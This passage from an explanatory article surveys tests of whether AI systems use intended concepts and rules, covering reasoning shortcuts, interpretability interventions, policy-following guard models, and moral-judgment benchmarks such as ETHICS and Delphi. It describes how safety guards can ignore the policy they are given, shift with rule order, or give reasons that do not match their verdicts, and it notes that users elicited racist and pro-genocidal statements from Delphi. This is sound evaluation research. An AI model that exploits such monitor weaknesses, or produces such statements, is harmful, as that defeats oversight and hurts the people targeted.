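| Logic tensor network | 0.82 | 0.46 | 0.72 |
| Concept bottleneck with some concept labels | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.45 |
| Plain neural network | 0.93 | 0.44 | 0.47 |
| Network built on CLIP, a pretrained image model | 0.90 | 0.43 | 0.81 |

Every network did worse under the ambulance rule, and the plain network lost about half its score. But better concepts did not reliably make a network more robust. The concept bottleneck had the highest concept score and the lowest score under the new rule. Bortolotti and colleagues think its final layer was too simple for the traffic rules, which would also explain its poor result under the ordinary rules. The CLIP network had the lowest concept score but did best under the new rule. Neither the CLIP network nor the plain network has named concepts, so the researchers had to estimate what they represented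 from their internal values, which adds error.

Pretraining on large amounts of data may help a network separate common concepts, but does not guarantee it. *Can VLMs Reason Robustly?* (2026) describes a test of a vision-language model, which processes both images and text, on the same kind of artificial traffic scene. The model's concept accuracy was 0 percent at first and 37 percent after further training on concept labels. On unfamiliar scenes it was 32 percent.

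### What removes shortcuts, and at what cost?

The same counting method shows how much each remedy would help the lender:

| Remedy | Assignments left, including the correct one | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| None | 27 | None |
| Require the network to reconstruct its input from the concepts | 6 | A second network, which is hard to train on complicated inputs |
| Add a task: waive fees if hardship *and* dependants | 4 | Labels for the new task |
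| Label hardship in every case | 4 | Annotators' time |
| Label both concepts in every case | 1 | More of the annotators' time |
| Detect each concept from separate evidence | 1 | Evidence that can be separated |

Training on concept labels is the most direct way to address the problem. In the worst case, though, a flexible network could learn the right concepts for every labelled combination and the wrong ones for the rest. Twenty-one yes-or-no concepts have more than two million combinations, although many of them never occur on the road. Vague concepts such as hardship are also difficult because people label facts differently when they know what rule the facts will trigger, as Balagopalan and colleagues found. A developer could have a large pretrained model produce the labels cheaply, but these models sometimes misidentify even basic concepts.

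A less laborious option is to label only a few typical examples of each concept and train the network to group new cases with the examples they resemble. *Right for the Right Reasons* (2025) proposes this, and *Soft Symbol Grounding for Prototypical Concepts* (2026) applies it to handwritten digits with one labelled image per digit. It works when the network represents instances of a concept similarly. Hardship may be too varied for this, because a letter about an eviction has little in common with one about a sick child. According to Marconato and colleagues' review, neither a few typical examples nor full concept labels removed all the shortcuts on the real driving images.

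Training a network on several tasks can make its concepts closely match those in the rule. In the 2023 experiments, Marconato and colleagues showed networks three pairs of digits. Networks that learned only the sums had concept scores of about 0 out of 100, and networks that learned only the products scored between 38 and 78. Those that learned both scored at least 98.

However, the fee waiver in the table treats hardship and dependants alike, as the original rule does, so a network could still swap them. Adding a third task that depends on hardship alone, such as offering a payment holiday, would leave only the correct assignment. But each new task needs its own labels, and a lender may not have a suitable task.

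Reconstruction prevents a network from giving two situations the same concept values, because it could not then rebuild both inputs. It doesn't prevent swaps. *Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning Shortcuts* (2023) gives an example with three yes-or-no inputs in which the network could rebuild the input from the wrong concepts. In another of the 2023 experiments, the training data contained only 16 of the 100 possible digit pairs. Reconstruction alone left the concept scores near 0 for all three methods. Adding concept labels and the penalty for using too few concept values raised the scores to 96 and 99 for two methods, but only to 47 for the third.

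When the training data included every pair of digits, none of the networks that had to read each digit separately learned a shortcut. The lender could similarly detect hardship only from bank statements and dependants only from a household form. But bank statements also show childcare payments, so the hardship detector might still learn to recognise parents. A letter that mentions both hardship and dependants would be even harder to divide between the two detectors.

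All these counts assume a fixed rule. A standard concept bottleneck also learns its final layer, which acts as the rule, so it can combine wrong concepts with a wrong rule and still produce the right answers. Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues (2025), in *Shortcuts and Identifiability in Concept-based Models from a Neuro-Symbolic Lens*, found that even combining several remedies often failed to produce both the right concepts and the right rule.

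If shortcuts remain, a developer can at least find out which concepts they affect. One method trains several networks on the same flags while encouraging differences between their concepts. If one network classifies a parent as having dependants and another classifies the same parent as in hardship, the flags do not determine what those concepts mean. According to Marconato and colleagues, five to ten networks are enough in practice. The lender could then pay annotators to label only the concepts that differ between networks.

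### Information a network holds and information it uses

Most networks have no named concepts to check. A developer can instead train a simple classifier, called a *probe*, to predict a concept from the network's internal values. For example, Zhang and Ashley used probes to look for legal factors in language models. A successful probe shows that the values contain information about the concept, but the network's decision may not depend on that information.

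Suppose a network refuses every loan with instalments above 800 euros. One of its internal values records the size of the instalments and another records their share of the applicant's income, but the final layer ignores the share. A probe could recover the share perfectly, and the developer might wrongly conclude that the network had learned the 40 percent rule.

The developer can expose the mistake with an *intervention*. They run the network on the warehouse worker's file, which has instalments of 900 euros and a share of 45 percent, and the network refuses the loan. They then replace only the internal value for the share with the one from an applicant whose share is 30 percent, and let the network finish its calculation. A network that used the 40 percent rule would now grant the loan, but this one still refuses. If the developer instead changes the internal value for the instalments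 to 700 euros, the network grants the loan.

Real networks usually spread a concept over many values, so the developer has to estimate which combination of values represents it. Changing that combination may disturb other information. As a control, the developer can make an equally large change to an unrelated combination and check that the decision stays the same. If changing the estimated combination doesn't affect the decision, the network may still use the concept, because it may hold a second copy of the information elsewhere.

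Interventions alone don't reveal reasoning shortcuts. Suppose a bottleneck network has swapped hardship and dependants. For an applicant who has dependants but is not in hardship, changing the value named "hardship" from 1 to 0 removes the flag. The decision uses that value, but the value stands for dependants. To find out what each value means, the developer also needs cases with known concepts in which hardship and dependants occur separately.

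### An audit of moral judgments in Llama

Language models that answer moral questions are much harder to examine because they have no list of concepts, and there is often no agreed rule for which concepts should matter. In *Frame-Conditioned Moral Computation in Llama 3.1-8B-Instruct*, Dasdan, Shah and colleagues (2026) looked inside a small open-weight model while it answered 54 moral prompts. In 31 of these, it had to choose between one life and five, as in the trolley problem. Some versions changed the mechanism that would divert the danger, and others changed facts about the people involved.

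Dasdan and colleagues used software from Transluce that gives each neuron a short description. A language model writes several candidates based on texts that activate the neuron, and the software keeps the one that best predicts the neuron's activity. The researchers then used dictionaries of terms and fixed rules to decide which descriptions concerned ethics.

By this measure, about 5 percent of the neurons listed for each prompt were related to ethics. The most active of these typically ranked third for the trolley problems and ninth for the other prompts. The model recommended intervening in 19 of the 31 trolley problems, recommended not intervening in one, and gave no definite answer in the other 11.

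These figures depend heavily on the descriptions. A neuron that responds to the number of people in danger might affect the verdict even if its description contains no ethical term. A neuron described with the word "justice" might respond mainly to news about courts. A single neuron can also respond to several unrelated things. Dasdan and colleagues did not check the descriptions against the moral prompts and kept only one answer per prompt.

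They distinguish how common ethics-related neurons are, how highly those neurons rank, what the model answers, and what causes the answer. Their study measured the first three but made no interventions, so it did not test the fourth. The 5 percent figure therefore does not show that ethics plays a small part in the model's answers, and a high rank does not show that a neuron influenced the verdict.

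Dasdan and colleagues point to three studies with stronger causal evidence. Yu and colleagues identified internal directions linked to moral concerns in several families of models, and changed the models' outputs by *steering*, or shifting the internal values along such a direction. Lee and colleagues compared steering directions with the internal changes in six models when prompts led them to correct their own moral answers. Liga and Yu steered the late layers of Llama 3 8B, a close relative of the audited model, and tested individual neurons. They included neutral prompts to check whether the effects were specific to moral questions.

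Such experiments show that changing a direction can change an answer, but they do not by themselves show that the model normally relies on that direction, since a large enough change can affect the answer in ways that never happen in ordinary use. Swapping internal values between two cases that differ in only one respect is a more natural test, and it is easiest to interpret when the researcher knows the rule. With Bench-Capon's benefit, for example, a researcher could take two applicants who differ only in their distance from the hospital, swap the internal values that represent distance, and check whether the decisions change as the rule requires.

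## Do models that read a written rule apply it?

A *guard model* is a language model trained to judge whether text or an agent's actions violate a policy. Some guard models receive the policy as text along with the case. Researchers can then change a rule, keep the case the same, and see whether the verdict changes, without looking inside the network.

Suppose an applicant asks a lender's chatbot for 10,000 euros, and the chatbot replies that she could easily manage 15,000. The lender's policy has a dozen rules, one of which forbids encouraging people to borrow more than they asked for. A guard model that checks the reply against this policy should label it "unsafe", the usual label for any violation. If the lender deletes that rule and no other rule covers the remark, the guard should label it "safe".

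### Three ways to give a guard a policy

Older guards, such as Llama Guard 3 and ShieldGemma, learn a fixed list of harm categories from labelled examples. A lender that wanted to add its rule about borrowing would have to label new examples and retrain the guard. Adding the rule to the input helps little if the guard has not learned to use written rules. *AdaGuard* (Feng, Ding and colleagues, 2026) tested Qwen3Guard-Gen-8B, a guard with fixed categories, by giving it written policies. The guard caught 26 percent of the violations in one test and 2 percent in another.

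A developer can also generate training examples from a written policy. Bai, He and colleagues (2026) produced part of the data for *SingGuard* this way. They extracted keywords from each category of their policy, had language models write harmful and harmless messages about them, and kept a message only if an independent labelling matched the intended label. This saves a lot of data collection, but a classifier trained only on such examples is still not given the policy when it judges a case. If the lender changed a rule, it would have to generate new examples and train the classifier again.

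The guard models from 2025 and 2026 that take a policy as input are trained on examples that each contain a policy, a case and a verdict. A lender, for example, should then be able to change its guard's behaviour by editing a sentence of the policy. Rules that ordinary code can check don't need such a guard, because the symbolic guardrails of Hong and colleagues enforce them without error. But telling whether a chatbot "encouraged" someone to borrow requires some understanding of language.

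Training a guard model on verdicts does not ensure that it uses the policy. If every violating conversation in the training data comes with the rule it violates, the model can learn to recognize bad conversations and ignore the rules. Bench-Capon's networks similarly ignored the distance condition because it almost never determined the outcome of a case on its own.

### Removing only the violated rule

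*LPG* (Li, Zhao and Xiao, 2026) tested whether guard models depend on the rule that a case violates. It used DynaBench, a set of conversations with policies that average 13.8 rules and contain up to 91. Removing the whole policy lowered accuracy by 12 to 20 percentage points because the models then answered "safe" to almost everything. This might suggest the models had been reading the rules.

They then removed only the rule or rules that each conversation violated, so that the correct verdict became "safe":

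| Model | Verdicts that turned to "safe" | F1 with the full policy |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, a small general model | 64% | 26.9 |
| Qwen3-4B with reasoning switched on | 82% | 55.1 |
| DynaGuard-8B, a specialised guard | 36% | 56.6 |

DynaGuard-8B had the highest F1 score but the lowest share of correct changes. In almost two thirds of cases, it still reported a violation after the rule was gone. One possible explanation for both results is that any policy triggers DynaGuard to check for violations, but its training largely determines what it classifies as one.

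The order of the rules also affected the verdicts, although it should make no difference. On a second dataset, DynaGuard-8B's accuracy fell from 81.7 to 74.2 percent when Li and colleagues reordered the rules. Qwen3-4B with reasoning stayed at about 77 percent.

The result shows that a guard model can train on many pairs of policies and verdicts, score well, and still not depend on the rule that makes a case a violation. Li and colleagues concluded that specialised training had weakened an ability that general models keep, but their comparison can't establish this because DynaGuard-8B and Qwen3-4B also differ in size. Comparing DynaGuard with the model its developers started from would test the claim directly.

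### What a change to "safe" leaves open

A change to "safe" is weak evidence by itself, because some models, such as Qwen3-4B, tend to give that answer anyway. We estimate from its accuracy and F1 score that Qwen3-4B caught only about a fifth of the violations when it had the full policy. If its 64 percent counts only violations it had first caught, the figure is based on fewer than 40 cases. If it counts every "safe" verdict after the removal, a model that always answers "safe" would score 100 percent. With reasoning switched on, Qwen3-4B caught about 60 percent of violations, so its 82 percent is stronger evidence.

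Some verdicts may also change just because the list is shorter. A tester can check for this by removing a rule that the conversation does not violate, which should not change the verdict.

A guard that passes this check may still react to a rule's topic rather than to what the rule requires. The lender could test this by replacing its rule with the opposite one: "The chatbot may encourage applicants to borrow more than they asked for." The conversation, the other rules and the length of the list stay the same, but the correct verdict becomes "safe".

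*What Do Compliance Detectors Read?* (2026) applied both tests to LPG, the guard that Li and colleagues built to fix the problems they had found. LPG does its reasoning in ten internal steps without writing it out, then gives a verdict and the number of the violated rule. In 182 cases that LPG had judged unsafe, these were the results:

| Change to the policy | Result |
|---|---|
| Remove the violated rule | 44.5% of verdicts turned to "safe" |
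| Replace it with its permissive opposite | 7.1% of verdicts turned to "safe" |
| Rearrange the rules | 92.5% of verdicts stayed the same |
| Add irrelevant rules | 2.7% of verdicts wrongly turned away from "unsafe" |

The last two rows show that LPG's verdicts were fairly stable, so random changes cannot explain much. LPG also gave the right number for the violated rule in 91 to 95 percent of cases. It could therefore find the relevant rule, but its verdict hardly depended on whether that rule forbade or allowed the conduct.

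LPG's training data may explain this. Each training case came with a new list of 4 to 10 rules in random order, which kept the guard from relying on a rule's position. But the list for an unsafe case always included the violated rule. Li and colleagues describe no step that removes this rule and changes the label to "safe".

They did include such cases in a modified version of DynaBench, where they removed the violated rules from 30 percent of the unsafe cases. On this version, LPG scored 72.2 percent and DynaGuard-8B scored 71.8 percent. These averages are weak evidence of whether either guard detected the removals, because a guard that missed every removal but gave the original correct verdict in every case would score about 85 percent. Measuring detection would require scoring the altered cases separately.

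A guard can be right to keep its verdict when a rule is removed, because a case may break several rules. In *SafePyramid* (2026), the average case violates about six, and the guard has to name them all. If a tester removes one of them, the guard should still answer "unsafe" and drop only that rule from its list. A general tendency to answer "safe" would not produce this result, so it is better evidence that the guard is using the rules.

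### One conversation, several policies

The remedy is to pair the same conversation with different policies during training and label each pair according to its policy. A guard that ignores the policy then can't fit the labels, because the same conversation can have different labels. This is the same idea as training on cases that fail exactly one condition, which made the benefit networks learn age and distance.

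Bai and colleagues did this for SingGuard, a family of guards for text and images. They varied the policy in several ways:

- They showed the guard the full set of rules, a subset, or a single rule that might or might not apply.
- They merged rules or reworded them under new titles.
- They changed the format, for example by shortening a rule to its title or by using letters instead of numbers.
- They changed what a rule covered, for example by adding an exemption, requiring evidence of intent, or giving another rule priority.

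The first and last kinds of change can alter the correct label, but rewording and reformatting should not. If the lender added the exception "unless the applicant asks for the maximum amount", a conversation in which she asked for it would change from unsafe to safe. A guard has to learn to follow such changes and to ignore new wording that means the same thing.

Language models also wrote new rules outside the original categories, such as limits on financial or legal advice. Other models checked that each rule applied to its example. Bai and colleagues acknowledge that these checks cannot remove all the bias the models introduce.

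They tested the guard on 2,000 cases, 500 for each combination of original and new label. These are the accuracies in percent:

| Original label → correct label under the new policy | Qwen3-VL-8B | Qwen3-32B with reasoning | SingGuard, direct answer | SingGuard with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe → unsafe | 52.4 | 64.8 | 76.4 | 75.8 |
| Safe → safe | 94.4 | 93.2 | 89.2 | 91.6 |
| Unsafe → safe | 73.8 | 73.6 | 68.0 | 72.2 |
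| Safe → unsafe | 38.0 | 51.8 | 54.2 | 57.0 |
| Average | 64.7 | 70.9 | 72.0 | 74.2 |

SingGuard was much better than the general models at catching violations. The version with reasoning averaged 66.4 percent accuracy on the two unsafe rows, compared with 45.2 percent for Qwen3-VL-8B. Its accuracy on the two safe rows was only slightly lower, at 81.9 percent compared with 84.1 percent, so the improvement did not come merely from flagging more content of every kind.

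The third row is the closest to Li and colleagues' removal test, and training brought no improvement over either general model there. SingGuard learned to enforce new prohibitions more often, but not to stop enforcing old ones. Reasoning helped with both kinds of change but increased the time per case from 0.4 seconds to about 7.3.

### AdaGuard's scores on two tests

Feng and colleagues used recomputed labels to train AdaGuard, which judges records of an AI agent's actions, including its tool use. Their dataset, AdaptiveSafety, has 10,939 training examples and 1,000 test examples, with policies of 1 to 100 rules. Some versions of an example change a permission, threshold or exception in the policy but keep the record. Others keep the policy and change the record, for instance by having the agent refuse a request instead of carrying it out. A third kind reorders or renumbers the rules, or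 adds relevant rules that the agent did not break.

The guard has to list every rule the agent violated. After ordinary training on labelled examples, it goes through reinforcement learning. A perfect list earns a reward of 1 and an unreadable answer earns −1. If the list names the wrong set of rules, the reward is:

$$R = -0.5 + F_{\text{set}} + 0.25\,F_{\text{seq}}$$

Both F values run from 0 to 1 and measure how well the guard's list matches the correct one, but the second also depends on order. Suppose an agent violated rules 3 and 7. A guard that names only rule 3 gets a reward of about 0.33, one that names rules 3, 7 and 9 gets 0.5, and one that reports no violation gets −0.5. The reward therefore gives partial credit for an incomplete list, unlike a reward based only on "safe" or "unsafe". It also includes a small deduction for long answers.

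The 4-billion-parameter version of AdaGuard judged 89.3 percent of the AdaptiveSafety test cases correctly, but only 71.8 percent of those in DynaBench. Both tests are about half violations, so constant guessing would score about 50 percent on either:

| Model | AdaptiveSafety | DynaBench |
|---|---|---|
| AdaGuard-0.6B | 82.6% | 51.4% |
| AdaGuard-4B | 89.3% | 71.8% |
| AdaGuard-8B | 89.5% | 76.8% |
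| DynaGuard-8B | 64.1% | 80.1% |
| GPT-5.2 | 76.1% | 83.1% |

DynaGuard-8B and GPT-5.2 did better on DynaBench than on AdaptiveSafety, so DynaBench is not simply the harder test. Each specialised guard did best on the test that resembles its training data. Some of the difference probably comes from the material, since AdaptiveSafety is mostly records of agents using tools and DynaBench is made up of conversations. AdaGuard may also have learned how doubtful cases are labelled in AdaptiveSafety. On that test, GPT-5.2 caught 94 percent of violations and AdaGuard-8B caught 82 percent, but 31 percent of GPT-5.2's flags were wrong, compared with 4 percent of AdaGuard-8B's.

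The smallest AdaGuard model scored 82.6 percent on its own test but did no better than guessing on DynaBench. It could not apply what it had learned from the recomputed labels to conversations and rules from another source. The larger versions could do so to some extent. AdaGuard-8B was still 88.4 percent accurate on AdaptiveSafety policies with 51 to 100 rules.

Most of the improvement seems to come from the labelled examples. The 4B model started from Qwen3Guard-Gen-4B, which scored 59.0 percent on AdaptiveSafety. It reached 89.9 percent after training on the examples and 89.3 percent after the reward stage, although the two evaluations differed slightly. Feng and colleagues do not claim that their results show transfer to entirely new settings, and they call for controlled experiments on which parts of the training matter.

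A more direct measure would score the altered examples in pairs and give a point only when both verdicts are correct. If the same record violates one policy but complies with another, a guard that ignores the policy gets one of the two verdicts right. Its accuracy is 50 percent, but its paired score would be 0.

### Detecting harm without the rule

A guard may also do well with a new policy because the policy forbids things that the guard already treats as harmful. Bei, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *PolicyMem*, provide a good test of this because their guard stores each policy separately. It turns a user's request and a chatbot's response into a list of 256 numbers, z, scaled to length 1. It turns each policy's description into eight perpendicular directions in the same space, the columns of a matrix $U_p$. The match between the conversation and policy p is:

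$$e_p = \lVert U_p^{\top} z \rVert^2$$

Each policy's score is the share of z's squared length that lies along the policy's directions, from 0 for no match to 1 for a complete match. The final stage receives only a summary of these scores, such as the highest and the average, and not the text, so the order of the policies cannot affect the verdict. A model that read all the policies as one list picked a different policy as the most relevant in 28.3 percent of unsafe cases when the order changed.

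Bei and colleagues used five safety datasets, each with its own taxonomy, or list of harm categories. They trained the guard on four datasets, without the fifth's policies, and tested it on the fifth. They measured how often a randomly chosen unsafe response matched one of the stored policies more strongly than a randomly chosen safe response did. The average was 0.958 when the guard had trained on all five taxonomies and 0.930 when it had not trained on the one being tested.

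They present this as successful generalisation, which it is for a general safety filter. But it also means that the guard barely needed the policies that define the violations. Some of this is legitimate, since different taxonomies probably forbid many of the same things. If a lender has deliberately dropped a rule, however, a guard that still flags violations of it is making the mistake that Li and colleagues were testing for.

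The guard could detect violations from written policies alone, but without labelled examples it was much worse at identifying which policy applied. When Bei and colleagues added the policies of one new taxonomy without any labelled examples, detection reached 92 percent of its fully trained level, but the guard's ranking of the relevant policies scored only 0.271, where 1 is perfect. With 50 labelled examples per policy, the ranking score rose to 93 percent of its fully trained level.

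*RePolicy* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result for agents. The researchers trained a guard to choose applicable policies from a library, then read them in full and give a verdict. To discourage shortcuts, they shuffled the policies, changed their identifiers and added decoys. After the reward stage, the guard's choices included the right policy 98.5 percent of the time, up from 94.4 percent. But it also selected an average of 3.2 policies per case instead of 1.9, which makes it easier to include the right one.

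Training the guard to select policies improved its final verdicts only slightly. Its average F1 score over six benchmarks was 88.2, compared with 85.8 for a version trained without policy selection and 58.5 for the original model. The benchmarks have fixed labels, so a guard can do well on them by recognising dangerous behaviour in general.

Policies that forbid otherwise harmless conduct are a better test of whether a guard model reads the policy. For example, encouraging someone to borrow more is ordinary salesmanship unless the lender forbids it. SingGuard's "safe → unsafe" cases test this kind of policy, and the guard got only 57 percent of them right, even with reasoning.

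### Does the stated reason match the verdict?

Some guards write out their reasoning before the verdict, so the lender can check whether the two agree. *ConsisGuard* (Wang, Chu and colleagues, 2026) describes two kinds of mismatch. In *under-enforcement*, the guard writes that the chatbot pushed the applicant towards a larger loan, which the policy forbids, but then answers "safe". In *over-enforcement*, the guard answers "unsafe" even though its reasoning identifies nothing that the policy forbids.

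The researchers scored each answer on whether its reasoning applied the policy correctly and whether its verdict followed from that reasoning, then took a weighted average. To create training data, they gave a larger model the policy, a case and the correct verdict, had it write the reasoning, and kept only the examples with high scores. They then adjusted the parts of the network most involved in writing the reasoning and choosing the verdict, so that the relation between them resembled the one in consistent examples.

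For the 7B version, these were the results on harmful requests:

| Training | Average F1 | Consistency score |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 69.9 | 8.02 |
| Filtered examples only | 81.1 | 9.11 |
| Filtered examples and the second step | 81.6 | 9.39 |

ConsisGuard also made fewer errors of both kinds than a version with ordinary training. But consistency and accuracy don't always rise together, because a guard can misread a case and reason consistently to the wrong verdict. In another comparison, a model trained with a standard method on preferred and rejected answers scored higher than ConsisGuard on consistency (9.65 against 9.36) but lower on F1 (80.7 against 81.6).

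Automated evaluators produced the consistency scores, and Wang and colleagues used the same two criteria to select the training examples. The guard may therefore have learned partly to produce what those evaluators rate highly. The researchers recommend more human checks.

The experiments also used one fixed policy, so a guard that had memorised it could write sound reasoning and reach a matching verdict without using the policy text it was given. LPG usually cited the right rule but rarely changed its verdict when that rule became a permission, so a correct citation can be misleading. LPG and ConsisGuard both learned from explanations that a larger model had written after seeing the correct verdict, so they may have learned to justify a verdict without learning how to reach one. AdaGuard's reward doesn't depend on whether its explanation is true.

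The lender can test both the explanation and the verdict by reversing the rule so that the chatbot may encourage larger loans. The guard's reasoning should then mention this permission, and its verdict should be "safe". If the guard still describes the behavior as forbidden, it has misread the rule or is relying on one it learned earlier. If it describes the permission correctly but answers "unsafe", and no other rule supports that verdict, the error occurs in the step from reasoning to verdict.

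## What can be tested when no formal rule gives the right answer?

Suppose the lender asks a language model whether a very expensive loan to the warehouse worker would break the vaguer norm "do not exploit people in difficulty". No formal rule defines the right answer, so the lender can't build a dedicated test set. It can only compare the model's verdicts with people's judgments, or with the model's own verdicts on related cases.

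### ETHICS and its harder test

*Aligning AI With Shared Human Values* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020) introduced ETHICS, a dataset of short scenarios about justice, duties, virtues, well-being and commonsense morality. In three of the five parts, the examples come in groups that share an opening but continue differently. A network earns a point only if it labels every example in a group correctly, so a network that uses only the opening scores close to zero.

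The researchers also made a second, *adversarially filtered* test from examples that other trained networks found hard. These are the average scores over the five parts, in percent:

| Network | Ordinary test | Filtered test |
|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 24.2 | 24.2 |
| GPT-3, shown a few examples | 39.3 | 32.3 |
| BERT-large | 56.1 | 27.7 |
| RoBERTa-large | 68.0 | 44.1 |
| ALBERT-xxlarge | 71.0 | 47.9 |

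On commonsense morality alone, BERT-large fell from 88.5 percent to 51.1 percent, which is about chance. Much of its ordinary accuracy probably came from surface patterns that predict the label but aren't what the norm is about. But the method itself causes part of the drop, because examples chosen because some networks get them wrong will tend to fool similar networks too. Those examples may also include cases that are ambiguous or wrongly labelled.

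### Delphi

In *Can Machines Learn Morality?*, Jiang, Hwang and colleagues (2021) trained a much larger network, Delphi, to judge everyday situations described in a few words. It labels "helping a friend" good and "helping a friend spread fake news" bad. Its training data, the Commonsense Norm Bank, contain 1.7 million judgments, made mainly by educated white Americans working on crowdsourcing sites. Most of the judgments come from an earlier collection of social norms, and about 21,000 from ETHICS.

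In the journal version, *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment* (Jiang, Hwang and colleagues, 2025), Delphi matched people's judgments on 92.8 percent of new examples from the Norm Bank, compared with 79.5 percent for GPT-4 and 60.2 percent for GPT-3. The researchers conclude that developers need to teach language models morality explicitly. However, GPT-3 reached 82.8 percent when its prompt included some examples, which was higher than GPT-4's score without examples. Part of Delphi's lead may therefore come from learning the Norm Bank's phrasing and labeling conventions. Delphi also reached 86.9 percent after training on only a thousandth of the data, so much of what it needed was probably already in the pretrained network.

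The public soon found cases that the test had missed. Carnegie Council's *Money Can't Buy You Morality* reports that visitors to the website easily got Delphi to make racist, sexist and pro-genocidal statements, and that a disclaimer appeared within days. Delphi also had trouble judging illegal acts. As an example, Discover's *Ethical AI Matches Human Judgements in 90 per cent of Moral Dilemmas* quotes the researchers as saying that being in a hurry should never excuse running a red light.

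A later version, Delphi-Hybrid, adds written rules. For "shooting a bear to save your child", it collects Delphi's verdicts on the whole sentence, on paraphrases and on the parts "shooting a bear" and "save your child". It adds verdicts from rules based on ten principles of the philosopher Bernard Gert, such as "do not kill". A solver then looks for the largest set of verdicts that do not contradict one another, and the majority verdict in that set becomes the answer. Accuracy rose by 3.7 points on morally charged queries that Delphi had handled poorly, but fell by 2.0 points on the Norm Bank.

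In this design, Delphi's judgment of the whole sentence has a weight of 3 and a rule's judgment has a weight of 1, so Delphi can override any single rule, including "do not kill". By contrast, the theorem prover that supervised the Pac-Man agent removed forbidden moves.

### Can an average opinion be a verdict?

Talat, Blix and colleagues (2022) object to the task itself in *On the Machine Learning of Ethical Judgments from Natural Language*. They argue that a model like Delphi at best predicts what the people who labelled its data would have said at the time. Such a prediction would describe opinion, but Delphi answers "It's wrong", which tells the user how to judge the act.

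They compare this with a contest to guess the weight of an ox, in which the average guess came very close to a weight that anyone could check. Moral questions have no such check, and the average view may be a common prejudice. They give the example of hostility towards Roma people, which the majority shares in some parts of Europe. They also argue that societies revise their norms through open disagreement, and that when a model gives the verdicts, there is nobody to argue with or hold responsible. They call such models "unsafe at any accuracy" because higher accuracy would not solve these problems.

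Some of the labels are not about morality. For example, when asked about drinking soy milk with a soy allergy, Delphi answered "It's bad", but doing so is unhealthy, not unethical.

In the 2025 paper, Jiang and colleagues reply that the Norm Bank records particular people's judgments and that publishing them does not mean endorsing them. They accept that crowds share prejudices and propose, following the philosopher John Rawls, that general principles should correct the judgments. They also say that Delphi is not ready to guide anyone's decisions. They cite research in law, anthropology and psychology that finds wide agreement between societies, in response to critics who think morality is too personal to teach to a machine.

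The fact that people agree about a great deal doesn't answer Talat and colleagues. Like Kim and colleagues, they object that agreement doesn't make a view right. Adding principles does help with prejudice, but somebody has to choose them, and Jiang and colleagues say they chose Gert's only as a demonstration. A more modest output, such as "most of our American annotators would call this wrong", would meet part of the criticism and give up little. It would also match what accuracy on the Norm Bank can measure, which is only agreement with the annotators.

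### Changing one relevant fact

A *minimal pair* is a pair of cases that differ in one morally relevant fact. For example, both cases could involve the same expensive loan. In the first, a worker has compared it with three other offers. In the second, she faces eviction on Friday and the lender knows that nobody else will lend to her. If people agree that the second case is worse, the tester can use the pair without a formula for exploitation.

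If the model's verdict changes in the expected direction, the verdict depends on something in the altered words and not just on the topic of loans. The model may still be reacting to the tone of those words, since "eviction" sounds bad in almost any sentence. A tester can check this by using the same words where they should have a different effect, for example by having the lender offer an interest-free loan to prevent the eviction.

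Delphi passes some checks of this kind. It labels killing a bear wrong, killing a bear to save a child okay, and exploding a nuclear bomb to save a child wrong, so the phrase "to save a child" doesn't excuse everything. Jiang and colleagues also wrote 259 situations with added context of varying complexity. Delphi's verdicts always moved in the same direction as people's, and agreement was 74.5 percent when the size of the change also counted. But Jiang and colleagues give "performing genocide if it creates jobs" as an example of a query where Delphi makes mistakes that people rarely make. A set of pairs written by the developers may contain few combinations this strange.

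### Changing only the words

Rewording tests change the description but none of the morally relevant facts, so the verdict should stay the same. If it does, the model is not relying on the words the tester replaced. A model that calls everything wrong would also pass, and so would one that judges by topic. Scoring each rewording together with a minimal pair would catch both, as paired scoring would for guard models.

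Someone also has to decide which changes are irrelevant. Nautilus' *AI Is Already Making Moral Choices for Us. Now What?* points out that Delphi labelled "becoming a robot" bad and "becoming a cyborg" acceptable. A thoughtful person might give the same two answers, because a cyborg is still partly human, so the difference does not necessarily show that Delphi failed to recognise near-synonyms.

Delphi's human rights test has a similar ambiguity. Jiang and colleagues combined 38 rights with 213 groups of people to make 8,094 statements, such as "poor people have the right to own property". Delphi rejected about 105 of them (1.3 percent). When the researchers changed "have the right" to "should have the right", it rejected about 16 (0.2 percent). The verdicts depended on the wording, but the two versions don't mean quite the same thing, because the first can be read as a claim about the world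 as it is.

Replacing one group with another in a statement about human rights is a cleaner test, because everyone has the same rights and the classifier's answer should not change. Delphi made no errors for groups defined by gender or sexual orientation, but its error rate was 6 percent for groups defined by wealth or class, and its bias was strongest against poor and homeless people.

Newer language models also react to irrelevant details. *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* (Zhu and Lazar, 2026) cites an experiment by Shaw and colleagues in which incidental emotional context shifted models' moral judgments by more than 30 percent, even in scenarios with little ambiguity.

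### New situations

*Held-out* situations are cases that the developer keeps out of training, so a model that classifies them correctly cannot have memorised the answers. But if the new cases come from the same source as the training cases, they probably contain the same surface patterns. Bench-Capon's networks scored 99 percent on new benefit applicants because those applicants shared such patterns with the training cases.

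In *AI for identifying social norm violation*, Neuman and Cohen (2023) built a classifier for breaches of social norms, reasoning that people who break a norm often feel guilt, shame or embarrassment. They took short personal accounts already labelled by emotion and counted 4,731 with those emotions as violations and 3,621 with pride or gratitude as compliance. They removed accounts that named the emotion and looked for simple rules to separate the two groups.

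Rules found in this way may work well on new accounts, because shame is associated with broken norms. But norms are defined broadly here to include being competent and successful, so one example is a man who felt humiliated after losing a fight. A lender that used shame to detect exploitation would make serious mistakes, flagging borrowers who are ashamed of being in debt and missing a loan officer who cheats them without remorse.

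Cases from a different source are a stronger test. *JETHICS* (2025) is a Japanese counterpart of ETHICS with about 78,000 examples. A model that did well on both would be less likely to depend on the habits of one group of writers, but a model could fail on one of them for other reasons, such as real differences between Japanese and American norms.

A language model may also have read a public dataset's test cases and answers during pretraining, so a case is only certain to be new to the model if its writers have kept it private.

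### Grading the reasons

In a real dilemma, people may find either verdict acceptable, so a test that checks only the verdict measures little. *MoReBench* (Chiu, Lee and colleagues, 2025) grades the reasoning instead. Fifty-three people with training or experience in moral philosophy wrote 23,018 grading criteria for 1,000 dilemmas. In some dilemmas, a person asks for advice, and in others, an AI system has to act by itself. Half of the dilemmas remain private.

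Each criterion has a weight from −3 to 3. A negative weight marks something the answer should avoid. As the researchers describe it, a perfect answer scores 100 and the worst possible answer scores 0. For the expensive loan, the criteria might be:

- recognises that the worker has no other offer (3)
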